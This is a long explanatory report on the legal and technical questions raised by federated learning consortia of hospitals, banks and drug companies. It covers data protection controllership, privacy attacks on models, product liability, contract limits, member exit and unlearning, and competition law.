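The second answer matters most, because the providers had chosen federated learning to avoid sharing patient data. Every patient in the training data had heart failure, so an attack that only confirms somebody was in it still reveals a diagnosis. The reconstruction attack is less convincing as IMY describes it. The attacker adjusts an invented patient's details until the model predicts a near-certain return to hospital, then infers that such a patient was probably in the training data, but a model can also give a high score to somebody who was not in it.

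IMY stressed that its conclusion does not apply to every form of federated learning. It suggested measures such as limiting the model's complexity and adding noise, but did not test whether either would have changed its conclusion.

IMY assumed that each provider was the controller for training on its own records. It did not decide who controls the central server or whether the two providers are joint controllers, so it's unclear whether the full-sum rule would apply to a leak from the server. IMY also left open whether one provider may lawfully process data that originated with the other.

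### The Norwegian banks

Finterai, the Norwegian start-up that wanted banks to learn from one another's money-laundering cases, took similar questions to its own regulator. The GDPR also applies in Norway, through the European Economic Area.

The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Finterai* concludes that the banks are the controllers because they always decisively influence why and how they use the data. Finterai would check the models for weaknesses and make sure they contain no personal data, so it would probably be a processor, though a final answer would need a closer look at the facts. The summary does not address whether the banks would be joint controllers.

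The second question was how much data the banks may collect. A joint model needs the same types of information from every bank. But the law ties what a bank must collect to how risky its customers are, so a bank with low-risk customers may have no legal reason to hold some of it. The authority thought there might be some types of data that every bank could be required to have, but advised designing the system so that banks obtain data only when they know they will use it.

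On security, the authority judged the risk that somebody could reconstruct customer data from the trained models to be low but hard to evaluate.

| | Swedish hospitals | Norwegian banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls local training | Each provider, for its own records | Each bank |
| Role of the server or supplier | Not decided | Finterai probably a processor |
| Can personal data be recovered from the model? | Possible, with effort | Low risk, but hard to evaluate |
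| Main question left open | Whether any exception to secrecy allows the disclosure | Whether the banks are joint controllers |

The regulators may have reached different answers partly because the projects differed. Finterai was supposed to check the models for leaks, while the Swedish providers described a plain system with no such check. Both regulators were giving advice. The Norwegian authority notes that its conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval, so a bank that followed them could still lose in court.

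### When a model counts as personal data

In December 2024, national regulators adopted a common approach through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings them together. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if nobody designed it to reveal anything about the people in the data. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

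A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract their personal data from the model or obtain it through queries. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or somebody else is reasonably likely to use, which depend on cost, time, the available technology and who has access to the model. A model that only a company's own employees can use may therefore need less testing than a public one.

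This test is hard for a federated consortium to pass, because every member has a full copy of the model and relevant data of its own. A hospital or a bank could easily do the "couple of weeks' work" that the Swedish providers estimated, though few would have a reason to. RACOON, the German radiology network, concluded that a trained model does not count as patient data. Under the opinion, that could be right for a model that outlines lung damage, but RACOON would need evidence for each model it trains.

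The EDPB requires a consortium to keep records of how it trained the model and what it did to prevent leaks, even if the model passes an attack test.

If the model contains personal data, one member's unlawful records can put everyone's model at risk. A regulator could fine the controllers or order them to erase the unlawful records. Where that isn't possible, it could order them to erase the whole data set or the model, if that is proportionate. In the three-hospital example, B and C could lose a model trained on 900 lawful scans because A added 100 unlawful ones. Regulators may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

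A company that buys a model containing personal data should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. If the seller has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to using it, and any earlier violation should not affect the buyer. A consortium that plans to sell its model therefore has a financial reason to prove it is anonymous.

### Can the body that sets the rules be liable?

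The organisation behind a consortium's steering committee may be liable even if the committee never sees a patient record. The leading case comes from online advertising, where the trade association IAB Europe wrote rules for recording whether internet users consent to personalised ads. Websites and advertisers followed the rules, but IAB Europe had no direct access to the data.

In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU ruled that an industry association can be a joint controller of the data its members use if it influences that use for its own purposes and so determines, together with its members, why and how the data is used. IAB Europe's rules were binding and covered how members stored and passed on users' preferences. However, its responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what third parties later do with the data.

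A Belgian court applied the ruling in May 2025. According to the Belgian DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court confirmed that IAB Europe was a joint controller for users' preferences and upheld a €250,000 fine. But it rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also a joint controller for data handled entirely within the separate system for auctioning ads.

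A federated consortium often has a body that decides which records qualify, how members format them, and what leaves their computers. If that body has purposes of its own, such as selling a platform or publishing research, it could be a joint controller and owe patients full compensation for a leak it helped cause. But it would not automatically be responsible for how a hospital used the finished model.

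The ruling also raises doubts about suppliers like Finterai. Fylgia's *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026) explains guidance that IMY published in June 2026. GRC Report's *Swedish Privacy Regulator Takes on One of AI’s Most Persistent GDPR Questions* summarises the main distinction: a supplier that follows a customer's instructions is usually a processor, while one that uses personal data to develop its own product is usually a controller. Under that guidance, Finterai would lose some protection if it used what it learned from the banks to improve a product for other customers.

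Data protection law matters less in drug discovery. AISB's protein structures and MELLODDY's compounds are not personal data, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its contract and on trade secret law.

### When a prediction hurts someone

If the stroke model misses a stroke at B, the family's simplest claim is against B, which treated the patient. In most countries they would have to show that B's care fell below an acceptable standard, for instance because a doctor relied on the model without looking at the scan. If the doctor acted reasonably and the error came from the model, this claim could fail.

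Under product liability law, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's 1985 rules left it unclear whether software counts as a product. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must write it into national law.

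Two of its provisions matter especially for consortia. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between defect and harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is plausible. In a federated project, the evidence is spread across several hospitals, and secure aggregation may have hidden the individual updates from everyone. The methods that keep members' data private during training could therefore make the model harder for members to defend later.

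The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not purely financial losses. If a joint fraud model leads a bank to freeze an innocent customer's account, the customer would have to bring a claim under other laws, mainly against that bank. When a drug company's model gives a wrong prediction about a compound, the company itself bears the loss, in its chemists' wasted time.

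### Who is the manufacturer?

The directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has one made and sells it under their own name, or develops one for their own use. These definitions are written for products with a single party in charge, and several parties could qualify as the manufacturer of a joint model.

| How patients come to depend on the model | Likely manufacturer | What is uncertain |
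|---|---|---|
| A company sells it under its own name | The company | Whether members' updates count as components, which could make members liable too |
| Each hospital uses its own copy | Each hospital, or all of them jointly | Whether a public hospital's care counts as a commercial activity |
| The consortium gives it away under an open licence and a firm builds it into a product | The firm | When a free release counts as non-commercial |
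| A hospital adapts it and passes it on | The hospital, if the change is substantial | How much further training counts as substantial |

No court can have tested these answers yet, because the new rules are only now taking effect. If several parties are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, as under the GDPR. A contract cannot limit what they owe that person, but it can set how they divide the cost.

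A consortium could set up a company to own and sell the model, which would give patients one obvious defendant and might shield the members from liability. But patients would gain little if the company had no money, and members that had built the model themselves might still count as manufacturers.

Medical device law also requires somebody to take responsibility for the model before it reaches patients. *Reality Check* (Fröhlich, Funck Hansen and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI models in European health care must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires thorough testing and continued monitoring, and that the EU's AI Act classifies them as high-risk. The device regulation places these duties on the manufacturer, usually the party that markets the device under its name. The manufacturer must also have enough financial cover for potential claims.

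Hospitals can avoid some of these duties for devices they make and use themselves. But under the regulation as the EU adopted it in 2017, they may not transfer such a device to another legal entity. It's unclear how this applies to a federated model. Each hospital could argue that it made its own copy, but that copy came from the server and contains what the model learned at the other hospitals. A cautious consortium would have one member or an outside company take on the manufacturer's role.

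None of the main hospital consortia appears to have put its model into routine care, so they haven't yet had to settle who is liable. The framework by Bottomly and colleagues comes closest to an answer because it assumes that one hospital is responsible for the model, but it doesn't cover what that means when a patient sues.

### When one member's data is to blame

B and C's two main complaints about A's contribution could be that A's scans were poor or that A had no right to use them. Either could be hard to prove. FeTS researchers found one site's faulty outlines only after training had ended, and MELLODDY's encryption hid each company's updates from the others. Even if B and C could show that A's labels were wrong, they would also have to show that those labels, not their own data, caused the model's mistakes.

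Contracts usually deal with such problems through warranties, which are promises that certain facts are true. A might warrant that it had a legal basis for using its scans and that trained staff had labelled them. If the promise is false, the others can claim compensation without proving that A was careless. Goodwin, the law firm that wrote about TuneLab, considers warranties on training data, and who pays if they are wrong, among the most important terms in any model licence. If the supplier had no right to share the data, doubts could arise about the drug development decisions and regulatory submissions of the company using the model. Goodwin is discussing licences from one company to another, but the point applies with more force to a consortium, where the model depends on every member's promise.

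### What the contract can shift

Companies rarely accept unlimited liability for a broken promise. *Neither Consent nor Property* describes how commercial contracts combine several kinds of limit. An exclusion rules out certain losses, such as lost profits. A basket is the minimum that losses must reach before anyone can claim, and a cap is the most that a party will pay.

Suppose a regulator orders hospitals A, B and C to erase their shared model because A's scans were unlawful. B and C spend €1.2 million on retraining and lose a sale worth €2 million.

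| Step | Amount B and C can claim |
|---|---|
| Their total loss | €3.2 million |
| After excluding lost profits | €1.2 million |
| After a basket that leaves the first €100,000 with them | €1.1 million |
| After a cap of €500,000 | €0.5 million |

A caused the whole loss but pays less than a sixth of it. The agreement may still be sensible, because a small hospital that faced a claim for €3.2 million would probably refuse to join. A higher cap backed by insurance would protect the others better, if an insurer would cover a risk with so little claims history.

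An indemnity is a promise to repay somebody else's loss, and is most useful when outsiders sue. In the earlier leak, where patients sued only C, an indemnity from A could oblige A to repay C's legal costs as well as A's share of the compensation. But if A has no money, C can't recover anything from A under either the indemnity or Article 82.

Outsiders can't see whether these consortia use any of these terms, because MELLODDY's and AISB's agreements appear to be unpublished and the National Cancer Institute's was still unfinished in 2026.

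Bottomly and colleagues, from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) and NVIDIA, offer a detailed framework for hospitals. They identify a lack of shared accountability between institutions as one of the gaps in existing standards, but their framework contains no wording for warranties, indemnities, caps or insurance. It instead sorts projects by the risk of the data and of the model:

- If both are low-risk, such as a simple model trained on records without identifying details and used only for research, a quick review is enough.
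- If the data is high-risk, reviewers check whether the model memorises records and can withstand attacks, and the hospital vets the people who run the system.
- If the model is high-risk, reviewers also check whether it suits its purpose, works at every site and treats groups of patients fairly.
- If both are high-risk, such as a language model that advises doctors using patients' genetic data, the project needs all of these checks plus encryption of the updates, added noise or both.

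These reviews could matter a great deal in a lawsuit because they produce documents that describe the model and its tests and list who had access to what. A hospital would need such records to prove it was in no way responsible for a leak, and a regulator would need them to decide whether a model is anonymous.

Some liabilities fall outside any agreement between members. Bottomly and colleagues warn about a new US Justice Department programme that restricts access to Americans' sensitive data, including human genetic data, by people and organisations linked to "countries of concern". A researcher who carelessly trained a large language model on such data could allow someone barred by the rules to recover the data from the model. An indemnity between hospitals would not stop the government from acting.

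Fröhlich and colleagues, who include staff of Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, estimate that meeting the legal and ethical requirements for using health data in Europe can easily take one to two years. Consortium members often then have to agree on costs, intellectual property and liability, and the difficulties grow with each additional party and country.

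## What happens when a member leaves?

A member of a federated consortium can stop training at any time, because its data never left its own computers. Taking back what it has already contributed is much harder, because the other members hold copies of a model that its data helped to shape. The only sure way to remove that influence from an ordinary federated model is to retrain it without the member's data. Researchers have built a model whose data owners can each withdraw their part, but no consortium covered here has adopted the design.

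The members have to answer five questions about leaving:

1. May a member leave in the middle of a training run?
2. Does it keep the current model?
3. Does it get later versions?
4. Can the others remove its contribution, and do they have to?
5. What does it still owe?

A contract can settle who keeps the model, who gets later versions and who owes what. Whether a member can leave mid-run or have its contribution removed also depends on how the training works.

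### Leaving in the middle of a run

None of MELLODDY's ten drug companies could drop out of a run on its own, because the masks that hid their updates cancel only when every company's numbers arrive. In the earlier example, A sent 19, B sent −1 and C sent −12, which add up to the true total of 6. If C disconnects before sending its number, the orchestrator gets 18. The true total for A and B is 7, so the result is too high by 11, the sum of the masks they share with C (4 and 7).

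In the usual form of secure aggregation, each member gives the others pieces of the secrets behind its masks, so that a large enough group can rebuild the masks of a member that disappears. Oldenhof and colleagues switched this feature off because, for privacy reasons, every company had to stay connected anyway. A model typically needed about 20 passes through the data, each taking between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, so all ten companies had to stay connected for roughly a day and a half to 11 days per model.

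In the reference system from GovTech Singapore's *Appendices*, a round succeeds if enough members complete it and fails safely if too few do. A member can therefore leave without spoiling the run for everyone else, but the difference between the totals before and after it leaves can expose its data.

### What a departure gives away

Suppose C takes part in one round, when the total is 6, and leaves before the next, when the total is 7. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract the second from the first and correctly conclude that C's update was about −1, even though the masks worked in both rounds.

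The estimate is exact only because A and B sent the same numbers in both rounds. In real training, they would start the second round from a changed model and probably use different records. If A sent 4.5 and B sent 1.8 in the second round, the total would be 6.3, giving a poor estimate of −0.3 for C.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) explains that secure aggregation guarantees privacy within each round but not across rounds. In the worst case, when members' models don't change from round to round, a server that tracks which members join and leave can work out each member's model. That assumption is most realistic late in training, when the model barely changes.

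MELLODDY's researchers worried about a simpler attack that works without subtraction. In every round, a rival tests the combined update for signs of a particular compound. If the test detects the compound until company C leaves and never afterward, C probably held it. Owkin, which ran the server, could not do this because it never saw the combined updates, but any remaining company could.

Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal remedy that lets companies join or leave only in groups. If three companies leave together, the others learn only that one of the three had the compound. A company that wants to leave would have to find others to leave with, or wait. It's unclear whether MELLODDY's unpublished contract contained such a clause. All ten companies reported results at the end, so the consortium doesn't seem to have needed one.

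### Taking a contribution back out

Goodwin warns companies that a contribution is hard to reverse once a model has learned from it, even if the contract requires the other side to delete the files. It advises them to negotiate how the model's owner may use the improved model, as well as the terms for the files. Subtracting a departing member's past updates would correct only the first round of training, as in the earlier example of hospital A.

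Retraining without the member works, and the computing may cost less than expected. MELLODDY's final year cost about $5,400 per training job, so retraining one final model with the remaining nine companies might cost around $5,000. All nine would have to reconnect, still have their old data and train in sync for days. If one of the five companies in AISB's first project left, the other four would need about 46,000 processor-hours to repeat the month of training. Each further departure would require another run, and the new model would probably be worse because it would have learned from less data.

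Restoring an older version of the model takes less work than retraining it. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* recommends recording which members trained each version and keeping earlier versions restorable. The recommendation is meant for dealing with faulty models, but the same records would let a consortium return to the last version from before the departing member joined. The remaining members would lose everything the model had learned since then, so this suits only cases where the departing member joined recently.

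Researchers have also developed federated unlearning, which tries to remove one member's influence without retraining the model from scratch. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) describes methods that correct the record of past updates, subtract the member's updates, or train the model in reverse so that it gets worse on the member's data. Goswami (2026), in *PrivEraserVerify*, reports removing a departing member up to two or three times faster than retraining. That would save a consortium like MELLODDY a few thousand dollars per model, which hardly justifies an approximate result. The speedup would matter much more for a large language model.

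Methods that rely on past updates also conflict with secure aggregation, because only the departing member has seen its own updates. It could hand them over when it leaves, but that would reveal what the masks protected. *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) proposes a method that does not need past updates.

### Checking that the model has forgotten

Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model retrained without the member. In a *FedCARE* (2026) test on a standard collection of small images, the model's accuracy on the removed member's images was 78.52% after unlearning and 78.63% after retraining. Accuracy stays high because the other members have similar images, so a model trained only on those would still recognise most of the removed member's. For a drug company, unlearning would remove only what its rivals could not have learned from their own data, so it would not make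 their model bad at the company's kind of chemistry.

Unlearning methods vary widely in how well they work, so a consortium can't assume that a method is effective because it is called unlearning. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) tests methods when the members hold one part of the model and the server holds the other. It averages the gap from the retrained model over four measures: accuracy on the remaining data, on the removed data and on test data, and the success of a membership inference attack. On one small image task, the average gaps for eight methods ranged from 0.4 to 33.7 points. Four methods were within 3.4 points, and two were off by more than 27.

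A member that has left also has to trust the others that the model has forgotten its data. One way to check is for the member to plant a backdoor in its training records in advance, a hidden pattern that makes the model give a particular answer, and later test whether the pattern still works. *Forgetting to Witness* points out that this test can only confirm that the model has forgotten the backdoor. The other members would also have good reason to object to the backdoor.

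Cryptography can give stronger evidence, but verification can take hours. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* tested a method based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show, without revealing the data, that somebody carried out a computation correctly. Verification took about half an hour for a small collection of handwritten digits and nearly seven hours for a harder handwriting task. The paper's own method was much faster, but all these models are tiny compared with the drug companies' models. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, expect such checks to become essential in fields like health care and propose a framework for who should check what.

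Successful unlearning may even create a new leak. Members that kept the old model could compare it with the cleaned one, and the differences would point to what the departed member had contributed. To prevent this, the consortium would have to make every member delete the old version, which is difficult to enforce when each runs its own copy.

### FlexOlmo, a model in removable parts

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model of the kind that some of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees wanted, which members train separately and merge once. They did so at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. FlexOlmo is a "mixture of experts", a model in which several blocks of parameters, called experts, sit side by side in each layer, and a small component called the router chooses which of them process each token (a word or piece of a word). In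 FlexOlmo, each data owner trains one expert:

1. Ai2 trains a model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. This took 512 processors three days. Every data owner starts from a copy.
2. Each owner puts two experts into its copy. One is the public expert, which stays fixed. The other starts out identical, and the owner trains it on its own data. The rest of the model stays fixed too.
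3. The owner also produces a "router embedding", a list of numbers that describes what its data are like. It starts as the average of the numerical descriptions of a sample of the owner's documents, and changes as the expert trains.
4. The owners hand over their experts and embeddings, and the organiser places them side by side. Nobody has to train at the same time as anyone else.
5. To withdraw an owner's data, the organiser deletes its expert and its embedding.

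The experts are compatible with one another because each was trained alongside the same fixed public expert. When the researchers left out this step, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

When the model runs, each layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x)_i)\, M_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input for one token, $r(x)_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$, and $M_i(x)$ is that expert's output. The layer uses only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and softmax turns the scores into weights. FlexOlmo uses four experts at a time. In a simpler version with two, suppose the router scores the maths expert at 3, the public expert at 2 and the code expert at 1. The layer would mix maths and public in proportions of 0.73 and 0.27. If the owner of the maths data withdraws, the public expert moves up to 0.73 and code comes in at 0.27. No number that learned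 from the maths data remains in the sum.

The researchers first tried this with public text and three further data sets (maths, code and educational text), and scored the models on 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (maths) | 42.5 |
| Best earlier method of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on the pooled data, with the same computing | 46.3 |
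| One model trained on the pooled data, with twice the computing | 51.5 |

The 46.3 model had enough computing for only half the data, so the last row is a better guide to how much separation lowers the score, which is a little under four points. With eight data sets and 31 tasks, the average rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. About half of that gain came from maths and coding, on which the public model scored almost nothing. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41%, but the two averages give 24%, so they presumably calculated it another way.

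They then removed the expert trained on news. The model got worse at writing news, and its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed.

Deletion is exact unless the organiser takes the optional step of tuning all the router embeddings together after merging, using public documents that resemble each owner's data. A program trained on the owner's own data picks those documents, so a faint trace of a departed owner could remain in the other embeddings. Skipping the step lowers the average only from 52.4 to 51.3. The organiser could instead repeat it after each departure, since it uses a tenth as much text as training one expert.

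### Limits of removable parts

FlexOlmo has shown that withdrawal works technically, but not yet with real data owners. Ai2 assembled all the data sets itself to imitate private collections. Real owners would differ more in their computing resources, skills and data quality.

An owner also hands over an expert that may have memorised some of the owner's data. Shi and colleagues gave the models the openings of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many they could complete almost word for word. A model that was not trained on the maths data completed 0.1%, the separate maths model 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with the maths expert 0.7%. They advise owners of sensitive data to train with differential privacy, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

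The router embedding is a second leak. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that FlexOlmo reveals the average embedding of an owner's private documents. Later training should blur this average somewhat. *MetaMoE* mixes in an average of public documents, which an outsider can't remove without knowing how many private records were used. In a consortium that weights members by how much data they contribute, the orchestrator often knows that number.

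Each new member also makes the model larger. With eight experts, FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them in use at any moment. *FlexMoRE* (2026) compressed the experts to a third of their original memory and kept or improved the scores on most tests.

Deleting an expert removes it only from the copies the organiser controls. Ai2 published FlexOlmo's weights, so anyone who downloaded them can keep using every expert. If each member of a consortium ran its own copy, a departing member would have to trust all the others to delete its part. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes keeping each owner's knowledge in a small add-on that runs only inside sealed hardware. The owner could then suspend or destroy the add-on without changing the main model, but everyone would have to trust the hardware and whoever runs it.

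Another design builds removable parts into a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares this with training a separate model for each kind of material that somebody might want to exclude. For ten exclusions, the separate models would take ten times as much training. The single model scored 0.94 for core performance and the separate models 0.96. The researchers wanted to control access to particular capabilities, and the method would suit a consortium only if its members could take part in the same run.

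MELLODDY's design already partly separated members' contributions, since a company that left would have taken its private head with it. The shared trunk would still have reflected the company's training.

### Terms in actual agreements

EFPIA's *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2025) is a public template from the European drug industry's federation for research projects under the EU's Innovative Health Initiative, MELLODDY's successor programme. The contract database Law Insider lists a different exit clause that appears in 16 consortium agreements. Olink, a maker of protein tests, publishes rules for a consortium that analyses health studies jointly. None of these three sets of terms deals specifically with federated learning.

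| | EFPIA's template | Clause in 16 agreements | Olink's consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | After agreeing a plan to limit the disruption | On request to the project committee | At any time |
| Money | Funding covers costs from before the departure | The member repays what it has received | No rule given |
| Earlier contributions | The others may ask for confidential material back | The others keep their access rights as if the member had stayed | The consortium removes the data within four weeks, but finished results stay |
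| Remaining duties | Reports within 45 days, and confidentiality, by default for seven years after the project | Continued access for the others | None given |

Under the template, if a departing member's late reports lead the funder to withhold or reclaim money, the member must repay the others, up to its share of the project. A coordinator can't leave until the funder has approved a replacement. The members can also expel a member, but only if all the others agree.

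The agreement's rules on confidential material would probably not force anyone to give up a trained model, because members need not return information they require to exercise their rights, which would include the right to use the joint model. The clause listed by Law Insider is tougher on a departing member. Applied to a federated model, it would let the others keep using the member's contribution while the member repaid its funding. That discourages members from joining for the early benefits and then leaving, but a hospital that has to leave because its regulator objects would face the same terms.

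A federated consortium could borrow Olink's rule, which separates finished work from future work. All members, including the departing one, would keep the version they trained together, and the others would train the next version without the departing member. For this to work, the next version has to start from a model that the departed member never influenced. AISB could do that by going back to the public version of OpenFold3, but a consortium that builds each model on the last one could not.

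GovTech Singapore leaves the terms of exit to the members, but its *Privacy and Security Controls* guide recommends revoking a departed member's certificate, the digital identity that lets its computer connect to the server. The guide sets out six steps for adding a site, but for removing one it only recommends that each project write its own procedure.

### Left, or sat out?

A company that misses a training run may still belong to the consortium. Boehringer Ingelheim and Sanofi were early members of AISB but took no part in its first training run. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) names the five companies that did, but doesn't explain why these two were absent.

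Neither Boehringer Ingelheim nor Sanofi appears to have announced that it left. Apheris counts nine members and names six of them as participants in the two projects so far. Boehringer Ingelheim and Sanofi could be among the other three, or they could have left.

AISB members choose their projects one at a time, so it is normal to sit one out. Astex and Takeda helped train the first model but are not among the four founding partners of AISB Bind. They would not receive the AISB Bind model unless they joined, though they still own the first model with the other three companies. Members therefore have less need to leave formally, since a company that loses interest can skip the next project and keep the models it already has. Whether a company that quit the network would also keep its copy depends on AISB's contract, which outsiders can't see.

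## When may competitors train a model together?

AISB's members choose which projects to join, but competition law limits what rivals may do together in them. Regulators worry mainly that rivals may learn one another's plans and compete less hard, or that a closed group may shut out competitors who need what it has. Joint training is usually legal if the members avoid both problems. Keeping each member's data on its own systems helps with the first but not the second.

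### What rivals can learn without seeing any data

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), information is commercially sensitive if a company in a competitive market would want to protect it. Prices are the clearest example, but costs, capacity, customers and plans for future products can also count.

Drug companies could reveal product plans before training starts, when they agree which laboratory test results the model should predict. Suppose five companies are building a model of antibodies, and one keeps asking for more work on viscosity, or how thick a solution is. Thick solutions are hard to push through a fine needle, so the others might guess, without seeing any of the company's measurements, that it wants to turn a hospital infusion into an injection that patients can take at home.

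Banks could learn about one another's customers from the model. Suppose five banks retrain a fraud model every month, and one month it gets much better at judging payments by small building firms. Each bank could suspect that one of the others has won many such customers. Secure aggregation hides which bank it was, but the Commission warns that combined figures can also help companies collude. If a few companies in a stable market are keeping prices high, a fall in the average price shows that one of them has undercut the rest, and they can all retaliate without knowing which one it was.

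Joint decisions about the finished model are also risky, because companies may agree not to compete on quality. In 2021, the Commission found that five carmakers that met to develop parts for cleaning exhaust gases had also agreed not to clean the gases better than the law required. Banks that agreed to hold back a better fraud model until every member was ready could face a similar objection, though a short delay for testing would be easier to defend.

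The fact that no raw data moved is a weak defence. The Commission notes that raw data can be less sensitive than processed information, especially if each company analyses it in its own way. A trained model is processed information, and in most consortia every member receives the same one.

The model's purpose matters more than the training method. If a joint model predicts that a compound is toxic, each company still decides what to do about it. But the Commission warns that rivals may be colluding if they feed sensitive information into a shared pricing tool. Federated training wouldn't remove that problem, because the rivals would still be setting prices with a model trained on data from all of them.

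### The EU's exemption for joint research

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits meet certain conditions. The EU exempts joint research in advance if it follows a set of rules, which took effect on 1 July 2023 and run for 12 years, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Several of the rules bear directly on a model consortium:

| Rule | What it means for a consortium |
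|---|---|
| Every member gets full access to the final results, for further research and for use | Members can't reserve the model for the largest contributors, though a university may agree to use it only for research |
| Competitors together hold no more than 25% of the relevant market when they sign | A few large banks in one country could exceed the limit |
| Members stay free to do their own research in unrelated fields, and in the same field once the project ends | A consortium can't stop a former partner from later joining a rival project |
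| Members don't fix prices or licence fees, unless they sell jointly | One joint company may set a fee for the model, but members that license it separately may not agree on one |

AISB's first project seems to meet the first rule, since all five companies own the weights. The market limit is harder to apply. The Commission measures market shares in the products or technologies that the research could improve or replace. For a protein model, that might mean modelling software, which drug companies mostly don't sell. No limit applies to early research that isn't yet closely tied to a particular product. A general model of how drugs bind would fit that description better than a model for one disease.

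The access rule is a problem for some schemes that reward members for their data. Karimireddy and colleagues would give a weaker model to a member that contributes little, and Colin-Mourre and colleagues would limit how much smaller firms receive. Either scheme would probably fall outside the exemption. A consortium can instead charge small contributors for access, as long as the fee isn't so high that it effectively keeps them out.

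A consortium that breaks one of these rules can still be legal. Regulators would first ask whether it restricts competition. If it does, the members must show that the project brings real benefits, that the restrictions are necessary, that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, and that enough competition remains.

Regulators can also withdraw the exemption from a project that meets the rules, for instance if it leaves too few independent efforts in the field. In the Commission's example, only two companies are developing a new electronic component, and each is about 18 months from launch. They combine their work, and one drops its prototype. The exemption covers the deal because the component would create a new market, but the deal would probably restrict innovation. A model consortium is less likely to lose the exemption this way if its members keep building their own models.

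### Less guidance in the United States

American companies had similar guidance until December 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in April 2000, which included "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* explains that the agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them out of date, and told companies to consult the statutes and case law.

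The two agencies have since asked the public what new guidance should cover, with data sharing among the suggested topics. Comments closed on 24 April 2026 (FTC). In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) published the views of a panel that includes former senior enforcers. Several members wanted safe harbours back, and one wanted clearer rules on sharing data through a common outside vendor, which is how AISB and FAITE work. The agencies don't appear to have issued a replacement. In November, members of the panel were still asking for guidance, now on whether AI laboratories may agree to slow down (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)).

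The National Cooperative Research Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1993 and 2004, still protects joint research ventures. Courts may not treat such a venture as automatically illegal and must weigh its effects on competition, including competition in research and development. Ventures get this protection without filing any paperwork.

The same law can also reduce the damages members pay if they lose an antitrust case. A company that wins such a case can normally collect three times its loss. If the venture has notified the Justice Department and the FTC, and the department has published a notice, the company can collect only its actual loss (Department of Justice), plus interest and legal costs.

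The lower limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification. If a consortium notified the agencies about a toxicity model and later built a pricing tool, members could face triple damages for the tool. Notification also makes the venture public, which may deter companies that want to keep their research partnerships private.

American authorities have also acted against outsiders that pass information between rivals. PolicyRisk's *Doomsday Med Squad Grows* summarises a settlement with Agri Stats, a company that circulated secret pricing information among competing meat producers. Agri Stats must now share older, less detailed data publicly, and a monitor will check that it complies. European regulators also see less risk in sharing old and combined data. In past cases, the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical, though the cut-off depends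 on the industry.

### FAITE's independent broker

FAITE, the project on biologic drugs, tried to keep its members from learning one another's plans while they prepared for training. AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and UCB launched it in November 2025 as a one-year pilot (FAITE Consortium (2025)). According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), their models predict viscosity, clumping, heat stability and chemical weak points. Rhino Federated Computing, a technology company, supplies the training platform.

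Before training, the five companies had to find out what data each held and what each wanted from the model, which they did through the law firm Faegre Drinker. The firm's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) describes how it coordinated the collection of information from each company and produced analyses that hid which company each piece of information came from. The companies then used these analyses to design and run the training.

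Secure aggregation can't provide this protection, because the members have to plan the project before there are any updates to mask. The arrangement also fits the Commission's advice that competitors use an independent trustee, who passes on only combined information that the others need.

Blinding works less well in a small group. Suppose the five companies hold 400, 900, 1,500, 2,000 and 12,000 viscosity measurements. If the broker reports only the total of 16,800, the company with 900 learns that the other four have 15,900 between them. If the broker also reports the largest holding, the members might guess whose it is, because they know which of them makes the most antibodies. The broker could say only that the group has enough viscosity data, but then no member could tell whether the others were contributing their share.

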